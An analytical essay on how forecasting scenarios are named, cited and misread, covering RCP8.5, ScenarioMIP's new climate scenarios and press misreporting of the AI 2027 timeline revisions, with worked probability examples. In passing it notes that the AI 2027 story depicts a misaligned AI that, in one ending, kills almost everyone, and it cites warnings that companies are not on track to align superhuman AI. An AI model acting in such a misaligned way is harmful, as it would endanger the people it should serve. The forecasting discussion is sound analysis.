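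Van Vuuren says RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome", but he also calls it a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". His remark does not necessarily support Pielke and Ritchie, because an unlikely future can still be plausible. Van Vuuren and Smith can both be right if RCP8.5 had, for example, a 5% chance in 2011 and has almost none now.

The best evidence for Smith's view is the state of the world when the scenario came out. McSweeney and colleagues note that clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries and that global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in the previous decade, which is about 4.1% a year. By the critics' own estimate, RCP8.5 needs coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century, which is only about 1.6% a year over a hundred years. Even a tenfold increase would take only 2.3% a year. An analyst who extended the trend in 2011 would have thought the scenario's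 coal use rather modest. Emissions also stayed near RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened out closer to RCP4.5.

Pielke and Ritchie can reply that ten years of fast growth are weak evidence about the next ninety, and that modellers could have seen before 2011 that estimates of coal reserves were shrinking.

It is tempting to let events decide, but they can't. Suppose one researcher gave RCP8.5 a 10% chance in 2011 and another gave it 0.5%. Both then watch emissions flatten, which had, say, a 5% chance of happening in a world on its way to RCP8.5 and a 60% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, their new probabilities are

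first: 0.10 × 0.05 ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.9%

second: 0.005 × 0.05 ÷ (0.005 × 0.05 + 0.995 × 0.60) ≈ 0.04%

Both would now retire the scenario, and both could feel that events had proved them right. They disagree as much as ever about whether it was reasonable in 2011. To settle that, they would have to argue about what people knew then about coal, solar power and politics.

The evidence about coal favours Pielke and Ritchie's case against the exact energy system in RCP8.5. But Smith argues more convincingly that emissions well above today's path were a real possibility in 2010, and that cheap solar power and policy did much to remove it. Neither view supports Trump, since nobody in this dispute thinks the IPCC predicted RCP8.5. The answer does affect how far to trust the newest scenarios, because if experienced modellers misjudged what was plausible in 2011, they could be doing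 it again.

### Is the new High plausible?

In September 2026 an op-ed called the new scenarios "forecasts", which set off another quarrel. If the seven scenarios were forecasts, they would contradict each other. In the highest, the world emits about a third more in 2100 than today, while at the low end people remove 10 to 20 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide from the air that year than they emit.

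The quarrel was also about whether High is itself too extreme. Emissions a third above today's by 2100 require average growth of

1.33^(1/75) − 1 ≈ 0.4% a year

Fossil emissions grew about three times as fast as that between 2005 and 2025, at roughly 1.2% a year. High's emissions growth also looks quite modest next to that of RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gas emissions tripled over the century.

The High scenario looks more extreme when judged by the events it assumes. Governments have to abandon existing policies and the growth of renewables has to slow even though they are cheap, and both have to continue for decades. Pielke's filter puts even Medium slightly above the plausible range, so High is well outside it. But the filter relies on a projection of announced policies, which makes it a poor test of a scenario in which governments abandon them.

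Van Vuuren and colleagues concede much to such critics. They call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and expect the High scenario to be near the limit of what is plausible, because they asked for emissions "as high as plausible". They also judge the scenarios plausible only if climate change does no damage, and note that this assumption matters most for the high-emission scenarios. A critic can therefore argue that floods and failed harvests would shrink the economy and its emissions before the world warmed by 3.3°C without contradicting them.

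Some of the disagreement may be about the word "plausible". ScenarioMIP attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so two people who both give the High scenario a 2% chance can still disagree about whether it is plausible. The designers also expect judgements of plausibility to keep changing, as they have between past assessments. If a later group drops High because emissions have fallen, a newspaper could once again report that scientists have scrapped their forecast.

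### The January 2026 headlines

The news about *AI 2027* began in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project announced that its new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models released with the story. The project said this was in significant part because the new model assumed a smaller speedup of research from AI before coding is fully automated. Much of the delay therefore came from a change in how the team modeled AI progress, and much less of it from anything AI had failed to do.

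Within weeks the press was reporting this as a postponed apocalypse. The *Guardian*'s story opened by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and it gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of "Humanity's End".

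The business magazine Inc. misrepresented the scenario more than other outlets did. Its article on the change, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opens by claiming that Kokotajlo had forecast the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030 in one of the two endings, and humanity survives in the other. The article adds that Kokotajlo now doesn't know if and when AI will destroy humanity, which wrongly implies that he once claimed to know.

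Later in January the AI Futures Project published a correction that sorted the mistakes by newspaper.

| Mistake | Where the team found it |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident about 2027 | *Guardian*, Inc., *Daily Mirror* |
| Comparing the old most likely year with the new model's output | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Comparing the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median | *Washington Post* |
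| Presenting a result based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |

The *Guardian*'s place in the first row is a little harsh, because its story included enough information to correct the headline for anyone who read that far. The story noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date. It also quoted Kokotajlo's post on X that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

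Comparing a mode with a median can create a false delay. The invented forecast had a mode, or most likely date, of September 2027 and a median of October 2028. A reporter who cited the mode one year and the median the next would report a 13-month delay, although the forecaster had not changed her mind. With Kokotajlo's real figures, his January 2026 median of December 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years when measured from 2027, but about two and a half when measured from his old median of 2028.

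The model's output is a third kind of number. The team's website showed the date that comes out when every setting in the model is at its median, and this can differ from the median of all the simulated dates. Suppose AI has to pass two stages, each of which takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability, independently of the other. The median for each stage is 2 years, so a run with median settings takes 4. But the nine equally likely totals are

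2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 12

and their median is 7. Neither number is a mistake, but a reporter who compares one with the other will find a change of three years where there is none.

The website used Lifland's settings by default until after the articles came out, and Lifland expected everything later than Kokotajlo did. The 2034 in the headlines apparently came from those settings. Lifland adjusts the model's results by hand, so 2034 was not really his forecast either. In January he put the automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model's result, and AGI a year and a half earlier.

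The 2027 date was one forecaster's most likely year for an early milestone, while the 2034 date came from a model run with another forecaster's settings and was for superintelligence, the last milestone. Between April 2025 and the revision, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. That is still a substantial delay, and newspapers were right to treat it as news.

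The mistake continued after the correction. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had not been 2027 since before *AI 2027* was published, and it had not been 2034 at any time since he began work on the scenario. By October he had also been moving his median earlier for most of a year.

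### Later, then earlier

The table follows both authors' medians for two milestones, using the team's posts. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, automated coder | Lifland, AGI |
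|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | – | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | End of 2029 | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | 2030 | – | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 | January 2030 | – |

The April figures for AGI are approximate, because the team said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's August median for AGI comes from a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's post. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028. If the reader is right, Kokotajlo's median was back in its original year sixteen months after publication.

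*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the turn in April, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" METR had revised its measurements of the length of task AI can complete, and new models had continued the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. At a steady pace of 4 months each, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder needs, from three years of human work to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which shortens the forecast by about another six months.

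By August the team had a method it liked better. Lifland and colleagues now looked at how much AI speeds up programmers and assumed that the extra speed, the multiplier minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a multiplier of about 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

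log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That leads to May 2028. His final median was half a year earlier because the full model also includes AI speeding up its own development. Two other methods, one based on METR's task lengths and one on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident.

The August post also changed what the forecasts assume, which a headline would probably leave out. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplements implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. From then on, all of them would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts conditional, and the published numbers can change even if the forecasters have learned nothing new. For example, a forecaster might think that AGI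 has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody interferes, and that there is a 20% chance somebody delays it beyond that date. Her overall probability of AGI by then is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If she starts to publish the 50% instead, her median appears to move earlier.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their AGI forecasts back by a few years, but they had earlier brought them forward by decades. According to the team's records, Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 at the launch.

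Such revisions are not a sign of bad forecasting, and most of them can go in the disappointing direction even when the forecaster is doing everything right. Take the invented forecaster who gave AGI a 34% chance by the end of 2027. Suppose she knows that a year later the evidence will have moved her either up to 60% or down to 20%. Her current figure has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, or she should change it now. If q is the chance of moving up, then

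0.34 = 0.60 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q), so q = 0.35

She has a 65% chance of having to lower her estimate and then reading that she has backed away from her prediction. Kokotajlo and Lifland may still have started with medians that were too early, since theirs moved later several times in a row in 2025, but a single revision would not be enough to show that.

### The authors' share of the blame

Some of the January mistakes were the reporters' own. Nothing in *AI 2027* supports the claim that the world will end in April 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues had also added a note on 22 November 2025, weeks before the articles, explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later. The note was visible above the story on the website.

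The AI Futures Project is largely to blame for the confusion between modes and medians. It called that mistake "tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". In April 2025 it put the mode in the title and the medians in footnotes and supplements. In December the team compared its new model with its old one but did not clearly explain how each author's own forecast had changed. A reporter looking for an old number to compare with the new one would naturally have used the 2027 in the title. The team's January correction included a table that separated modes, medians and model outputs, which the December announcement should have had.

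The website's default settings were a smaller fault. The dates used Lifland's settings, as a note in the top left corner explained, but Kokotajlo was the author journalists knew, so they assumed the numbers were his. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

Putting 2027 in the title was the most avoidable problem. Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at the launch, so he thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI. The title would probably have to be explained away within three years, and the first explanations came after nine months. With a different title, reporters could still have written bad headlines by confusing Lifland's numbers with Kokotajlo's, but they would have had no famous date to call delayed.

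In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier in a post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "After all" suggests that they had predicted 2027 and then abandoned that prediction, which is how the newspapers had reported it in January.

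## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, which six modelling teams had developed from four storylines. It called all 40 "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". Scientists have argued about that decision ever since. ScenarioMIP also declined to assign probabilities in 2026, whereas the AI Futures Project publishes probabilities for the dates it forecasts.

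The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected early to scenarios without probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people need to know how likely warming is before they can decide what to do about it. He added that if experts gave no probabilities, less knowledgeable readers would supply their own.

Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) answered that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios. In the natural sciences, researchers can often repeat an experiment and count how often each result occurs. They can't do this for the choices people make about energy, technology and politics over a century, because those choices happen only once.

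### Testing the two arguments

Events soon supported Schneider's guess about readers. By July 2001 climate scientists had published a projection of warming in the journal *Science* that treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Reading "equally valid" as "equally likely" gives different probabilities depending on what one counts. The IPCC sorted its scenarios into four families and six groups, and three of the groups belonged to one family, A1. Weighting the groups equally gives A1 a 50% chance and its fossil-fuel-intensive version about 17%, while weighting the families equally gives 25% and about 8%.

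RCP8.5 was published without a probability. People who called it "business as usual" and meant "where we are heading" were in effect giving it a probability near 100%. An official figure of, say, 5% would have made that harder, but might not have prevented it. Many users never saw the pathway's population or coal assumptions, and they might have missed the probability too.

Grübler and Nakicenovic are right that nobody can count outcomes here, but this rules out only probabilities based on counted outcomes. A probability can also express a degree of confidence, as bookmakers' odds do for an election that will happen once. Anyone can check such odds over many elections by seeing whether candidates with a 20% chance win about a fifth of the time. No forecaster of emissions in 2100 will ever have a record of century-long forecasts to check. A probability for RCP8.5 can still express an expert's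 confidence, but it is very hard to show that one expert's figure is better than another's.

People also react to forecasts. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider this kind of behaviour largely impossible to predict. Suppose very high emissions have a 30% chance if nobody publishes a figure, and each 10 points in a published figure prompts enough climate policy to lower the chance by 5 points. A group that publishes 30% brings the true chance down to 15%, so its forecast is wrong because people believed it. Only one figure stays right after publication:

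p = 0.30 − 0.5p, so p = 0.20

A forecast can therefore be consistent even when people respond to it. But the forecaster has to know how strongly they will respond, and nobody knows that for climate policy over 75 years.

Schneider's remedy also has a weakness. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, warned that officials will give the most credence to probabilities that suit their own values and priorities. If one group of experts says 1% and another says 10%, an official can choose between them much as she would have chosen her own number. Published figures would still help a little, because she would have to explain why she rejected the other group's reasons.

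### Attempts to quantify emissions

Several teams have estimated probabilities anyway, by quite different methods.

Liu and Raftery (2021) statistically extended countries' trends in population, income per person and emissions per unit of income, and expressed the uncertainty as a spread of possible futures. A later version of *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) gives their median for cumulative emissions, without the effect of the Paris Agreement, as about 850 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 to 2100. That is about 40% of the roughly 2,100 billion tonnes from 2020 to 2100 in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. But the median alone doesn't show how likely emissions are to be as high as in SSP5-8.5.

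*Probabilistic Projections* itself uses a simple integrated assessment model, calibrated to data, and varies the assumptions about how much fossil fuel is available. It puts the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's total emissions below 1%. But the model does not let coal regain a larger share of the world's energy, which is exactly what happens in SSP5-8.5. Suppose the chance is 0.5% without a return to coal, and a return to coal has a 3% chance and would lead to such emissions 30% of the time. Then the overall chance is

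0.97 × 0.005 + 0.03 × 0.30 ≈ 1.4%

These numbers are invented, but they show how an event outside the model can contribute more to a small probability than everything inside it.

In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) tried to model the politics, using a simulation that includes feedbacks among public opinion, political institutions, technology costs and the climate. They used observations to narrow down its settings, ran it 100,000 times, and sorted the runs into five clusters with warming between 1.8°C and 3.6°C in 2100. According to Skeptical Science's *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success*, the largest cluster contains nearly half the runs and leads to about 2.3°C.

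The clusters give no direct probability for RCP8.5, but even the warmest stays below the 4.3°C that the IPCC estimated for that scenario. Carbon Brief's *How to model society's response to climate change* describes warming of 4°C to 5°C as increasingly unlikely. It also reports that one of the model's pathways closely resembles countries' Paris Agreement pledges, which the researchers had not used to build or calibrate the model. The match is encouraging, but a share of simulated runs is a probability only if the modellers chose the right range of settings.

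The most detailed estimates start from expert judgement. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, needed probabilities to calculate the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Their emissions projections, from Resources for the Future, draw on experts' estimates of future population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. Raftery is a co-author, so these results are not fully independent of his own.

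Marcus Sarofim of the US Environmental Protection Agency and his colleagues then compared 10,000 of these projections with the standard scenarios, in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*. Only three projections, or 0.03%, had higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, so three more would have doubled the estimated chance of exceeding that scenario.

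The chance that forcing exceeds 8.5 watts per square metre is much higher, because more carbon dioxide and methane than expected could stay in the air.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions above SSP5-8.5 in 2100 | 0.03% |
| Forcing above 8.5 watts in 2100 | 0.5% |
| Forcing above 8.5 watts in 2150 | 7% |
| Forcing above 8.5 watts in 2300 | 20% |

The question "How likely is RCP8.5?" has several reasonable answers, depending on whether it refers to the emissions or the forcing, and by what date.

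In *Certainties and Uncertainties*, Sarofim (2026) calls the projections outdated because renewable energy and storage have improved faster than the experts anticipated. He also thinks the analysis underestimates how extreme the climate's response could be. The first problem makes the probabilities too high and the second makes them too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

More recent work reaches a similar conclusion without giving a precise figure. In *Literature-informed likelihoods of future emissions and temperatures*, Venmans and Carr reviewed expert surveys, technology costs and fossil fuel supply to produce likelihoods for financial stress tests. They judge emissions far above current policies, or far below what governments have pledged, to be relatively unlikely. The approaches give much more similar results for the extremes than for the middle. For instance, estimates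 from four integrated assessment models make SSP5-8.5 unlikely after 2050 but differ on which of the other pathways is most likely.

### Why ScenarioMIP gives no probabilities

The ScenarioMIP team knew of this research when it designed its new set of seven scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite Liu and Raftery, Moore and colleagues, and Rennert and colleagues, and say such studies can be valuable. But they decline to assign probabilities to the scenarios because the estimates require methodological choices and subjective judgements that are "not widely shared across the community".

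In place of numbers, Van Vuuren and colleagues distinguish three terms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Likely | Has a relatively high probability, given current trends and common expectations |
| Plausible | Has a likelihood that is not negligible |
| Feasible | People could carry it out under realistic assumptions |

Feasibility matters mostly for scenarios with strong climate policy. It depends on geophysical, technological, economic, sociocultural and institutional factors. A scenario can be feasible without being likely. For example, governments could perhaps close every coal plant by 2040, but few people expect them to.

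One suggested test of plausibility is whether a chain of causes that fits current science could lead to the outcome. This test can rule out a scenario that needs more coal than anyone could mine, but it can't distinguish a 10% chance from a 0.1% chance. The designers admit that the final judgement is subjective.

ScenarioMIP calls a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the project's purposes, so the word has no fixed meaning outside the project. A climate modelling centre with computing time for seven scenarios can sensibly drop one that an insurer would still want to examine.

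Sarofim and colleagues chose a probability threshold of 1% for general climate analysis, while acknowledging that others might choose differently. They noted that few people carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is below 10%, while experts have recommended that a nuclear plant's annual risk of a large, early release of radioactivity be no more than one in a million. By the 1% standard, a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre is too unlikely to matter in 2100 but not in 2150. They suggested that researchers could keep a very high scenario or run their models past 2100. ScenarioMIP has now asked modellers to run all seven of its scenarios to at least 2150.

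ScenarioMIP's own test of plausibility is subjective, so subjectivity alone can't justify leaving out probabilities. A better reason is that committee members may agree that a scenario deserves study while their estimates of its probability range from 2% to 15%, and a single official number would hide this disagreement. The committee could publish the range instead. Readers would then know that no member considered the scenario likely, which many readers of RCP8.5 missed.

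### What an unlikely scenario adds

An invented example shows what probabilities are for. Suppose an economy faces three climate scenarios.

| Scenario | Chance | Loss of output | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Middle | 70% | 3% | 2.10% |
| High | 5% | 8% | 0.40% |
| Expected loss | | | 2.75% |

A newspaper that cites only the high scenario's 8% loss reports nearly three times the expected loss of 2.75% (8 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 2.9). But the high scenario contributes 0.40 percentage points of that expected loss, so a ministry that ignores it as unlikely leaves out about 15% of the total (0.40 ÷ 2.75).

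The high scenario's share of the expected loss depends on how much damage it would do. If it would destroy 40% of output instead of 8%, the expected loss rises from 2.75% to 4.35%, and the high scenario accounts for nearly half of it. If the damage stays at 8% but the scenario's chance doubles from 5% to 10%, with the middle scenario's chance falling by five points, the expected loss rises only to 3%. In this example, learning how much damage the high scenario would do is more useful than arguing about whether its chance is 5% or 10%.

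Luke Kemp and colleagues made a case of this kind in 2022 in *Climate Endgame*, which calls for more research on catastrophic climate change. They want researchers to find out whether it could cause mass extinctions, kill people on a very large scale, or set off chains of other disasters, such as wars or financial crises. They also want this evidence combined with what is known about other global dangers. They expect the research to improve emergency planning and resilience and to "help galvanize action".

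Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic climate risks should be "neither understated nor overstated". Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study. Researchers can study extremes without thinking them likely, but those who hope to galvanize the public have an incentive to leave out the probability.

The ensemble that gives SSP5-8.5's emissions a 0.03% chance still shows a 5% chance of more than 4.2°C of warming in 2100, with a median of 2.8°C. Lower emissions could produce extreme warming if the climate responds strongly, so researchers can study a world 4°C warmer without defending RCP8.5's tenfold growth in coal.

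Sarofim gives another reason to look beyond the middle of the range when planning adaptation. In his example, a town that prepares for 30 cm of sea-level rise wastes some money if the sea rises 20 cm, but if it rises 40 cm, the flood damage will probably cost far more than the extra protection would have. He therefore recommends planning for something rather worse than the median.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

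Some planners work without an agreed set of probabilities. Smith and Stern (2011) argue that people who lack usable probabilities cannot do a standard expected-utility analysis, which weights every outcome by its probability, but can still act rationally by managing the risks.

Lempert and colleagues describe how to choose a plan without first settling the probabilities. They use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. In the usual method, which they call "predict-then-act", analysts settle the probabilities and then pick the plan with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues propose starting with the plans instead. Analysts run each plan through thousands of simulated futures, identify the futures in which it does badly and look for cheap ways to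 protect against them. The aim is a robust plan, which does reasonably well across a wide range of futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

Suppose a port can go without a sea wall, build a full wall now, or lay wide foundations now and add the wall later if the sea rises fast. The table gives invented total costs in millions of dollars, including flood damage.

| Plan | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
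|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 10 | 80 | 600 |
| Foundations now | 40 | 100 | 220 |
| Full wall now | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Keep the low scenario's chance at 25% and let p be the chance of the high one. The average costs are then

no wall: 62.5 + 520p

foundations now: 85 + 120p

full wall now: 150

Laying the foundations is cheapest on average for any p between about 5.6% and 54%. An expert who says 10% and another who says 50% can therefore agree on the plan. If they said 2% and 10% instead, they would only have to settle whether p is above about 5.6% to agree.

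At a probability of exactly 5%, building no wall is cheaper on average by $2.5 million. Many ports would still lay the foundations, because doing so saves $380 million in the high scenario. Planners can formalise that preference by comparing the cost of each plan with that of the best plan for the same scenario. They call the largest gap the plan's maximum regret. It is $450 million for no wall, $140 million for a full wall and only $70 million for the foundations.

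Maximum regret can be calculated without probabilities, but choosing which scenarios are plausible enough to include still requires a judgment about likelihood, and that choice can determine which plan comes out best. In a fourth, even more extreme scenario, the three plans might cost $2,000 million, $1,000 million and $200 million, in the order of the table. Adding this scenario would raise the maximum regret for the foundations to $800 million and make the full wall the best choice, although nobody has said how likely the scenario is.

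*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) looks for emissions cuts that hold up when models are uncertain. The researchers test these cuts on five socioeconomic pathways, one of them SSP5, whose benchmark versions they call "business as usual". They mention newer probabilistic projections but do not use them. Before acting on the result, readers should check that it also holds in the other four pathways.

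Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is subjective, since analysts choose the models, the range of futures and the plans. They recommend the usual method where science can set firm bounds on a problem or where there are few ways to hedge. They still use probabilities once they have a robust plan, asking how likely a bad future would have to be to justify abandoning it, as with the 5.6% above.

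The two camps disagreed again after Hausfather and Peters, writing in *Nature* in January 2020, criticised the use of RCP8.5. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), planning researchers from New Zealand, the Netherlands and the United States rejected both as a foundation for assessing climate risk. They are probably right that the exact probability is a distraction for a port that can add to its wall later. But a robust plan does not help readers who want to know how much warming to expect, as many of those who misread RCP8.5 did.

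### What the AI distributions leave out

In *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know*, Sharpe (2019) argues that climate scientists should plot risks as probability over time. The AI Futures Project does something similar for AI. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published three forecasters' full probability distributions for when an automated coder would arrive.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
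|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The table tells readers more than a story with one date can. The three forecasters' earliest dates are within five months of each other, while their latest dates span 40 years. They all think the automated coder could arrive very soon, and they disagree mainly about how long it might take if it doesn't. That could help someone choosing a career, since a plan that works only if AI arrives by 2030 looks much riskier on Lifland's figures than on Kokotajlo's.

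The exact shape of such curves deserves less trust. In November Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, to which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. An outcome with a 4% chance will sometimes happen, but it should also make people doubt the model. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model, and a reasonable alternative would have given the same outcome a 30% chance. Her confidence should fall to

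0.80 × 0.04 ÷ (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 35%

Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but reached no firm conclusion about the cause. The estimate of 1.7 could itself be wrong. It relies on work by METR, which would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The curves also give no probability for the plot of *AI 2027*. They cover when AI reaches certain abilities, but in the story China also steals the leading model, the AI is misaligned and a committee votes on slowing down. The November post discusses some of these steps in words, warning that companies "are not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Readers interpret "probably" in very different ways, so numbers would help here too, such as the chance of a theft if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in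 2027. The group has already published such a number for its recommended plan in *AI 2040*.

Finally, the forecasters now assume that nobody will slow AI down by much, so their forecasts leave out the chance that somebody will. This is a sensible way to handle human choices, and Dessai and Hulme had similarly suggested combining conditional probabilities with scenarios for climate. It is especially sensible for a group that is publicly calling for a slowdown, because its forecasts might help bring one about.

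But readers then have to supply the missing probability themselves, as Schneider said they would. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one. If s is the chance of a slowdown, the overall chance is

0.60 − 0.45s

Two readers can accept the same published forecast and still differ on whether they should expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A reader who gives a slowdown a 10% chance gets a probability of about 56%, while one who gives a slowdown a 50% chance gets about 38%.

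## How to label and cite a scenario

Scenario makers who publish no probabilities can still make a scenario harder to misread by choosing a better name, reporting the results differently or attaching a note. They have tried all three, with mixed success. How other writers cite a scenario matters at least as much, because most readers first learn about it from them.

### What readers infer from a name

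| Named after | Example | What the name conveys | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing | RCP8.5 | The change in the Earth's energy balance in 2100 | That the number is a temperature |
| Emission level | Medium | Roughly where the scenario falls in its set | That the middle scenario is the most likely |
| Assumed policy | Current Policies | The main assumption | That policies will stay as they are |
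| Year | *AI 2027* | When the main events happen | That the authors are confident of the year |

The label "RCP8.5" contains a precise forcing number, but people outside climate science couldn't tell from it what sort of world the scenario described. That probably helped "business as usual" catch on as a description.

Van Vuuren and colleagues named ScenarioMIP's seven new scenarios after their emission trends. "High" is easier to understand than "8.5", but it only means high relative to the other scenarios in the set. Hausfather calculates that High emits about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5, the top scenario of the previous set. A "high-emission scenario" in a 2022 paper may therefore have about twice the emissions of one in a 2027 paper.

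The new names also don't rank the scenarios by warming. In Hausfather's analysis, High-to-Low reaches 2.8°C in 2100 and Medium reaches 2.9°C. Readers could mistake "Medium" for the best guess, a problem the four RCPs didn't have because none was a middle pathway.

The same name can refer to different experiments. Climate modellers can run the High scenario from emissions (files labelled esm-scen7-h) or from fixed concentrations (scen7-h), but a newspaper will call both "High".

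A scenario name based on policy shows readers which assumption to question, but it can go out of date. The Medium scenario freezes policies as of 2025, and nobody should call those policies current by 2030. "2025 Policies" would be a better name than "Medium" or "Current Policies", although it would still leave out assumptions about population and technology costs.

A year in a scenario's title can mean several things, and the title alone doesn't show which. In *AI 2027*, it is the year its authors thought most likely for the main events. In *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence until that year under a plan its authors recommend. In the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), it is just the year for which officials describe the state of AI.

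### Degrees instead of scenarios

Researchers can often leave out the scenario's name by reporting what happens at a given level of global warming. For example, the IPCC's sixth assessment estimated that extreme heat that used to occur once in ten years would occur about 4 times in ten years at 1.5°C of warming, between 5 and 6 times at 2°C, and more than 9 times at 4°C.

To estimate the heat at, say, 2°C of warming, researchers find the 20-year period in which each model run averages that much warming and measure the heat in those years. Runs of different scenarios reach 2°C at different dates, but the heat at that point is usually similar, so researchers can combine the runs, and a reader who thinks RCP8.5 was absurd can still accept the result.

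This also avoids a pointless argument about what caused the warming. Hausfather gives a warming range for 2100 of 2.2°C to 3.9°C under the Medium scenario and 2.6°C to 4.4°C under High. Warming of 3.9°C could therefore come from moderate emissions and a very sensitive climate, or from higher emissions and a less sensitive one, and a farmer would face much the same heat in either case.

But the farmer also needs to know when it will arrive. Under Medium, the world passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110. Under High it passes 3°C before 2100. Suppose the same damage arrives in 2085 in one scenario and in 2110 in another. If a government discounts future costs by 3% a year, the earlier damage counts for

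1.03²⁵ ≈ 2.1

times as much today. The number of people in the way of a flood or heatwave may also change a great deal in those 25 years.

A warming level becomes ambiguous when temperatures rise and then fall. In the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C around mid-century and drops to 1.6°C by 2100. The world reaches 1.6°C twice, and by the second time ice sheets have had decades longer to melt.

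Like RCP8.5, "at 4°C" has no probability attached, so a careless writer can just as easily present it as a forecast. It is safer to add a date and the condition it depends on, as in "at 2°C, which the world would reach around 2050 if the policies of 2025 stayed in place".

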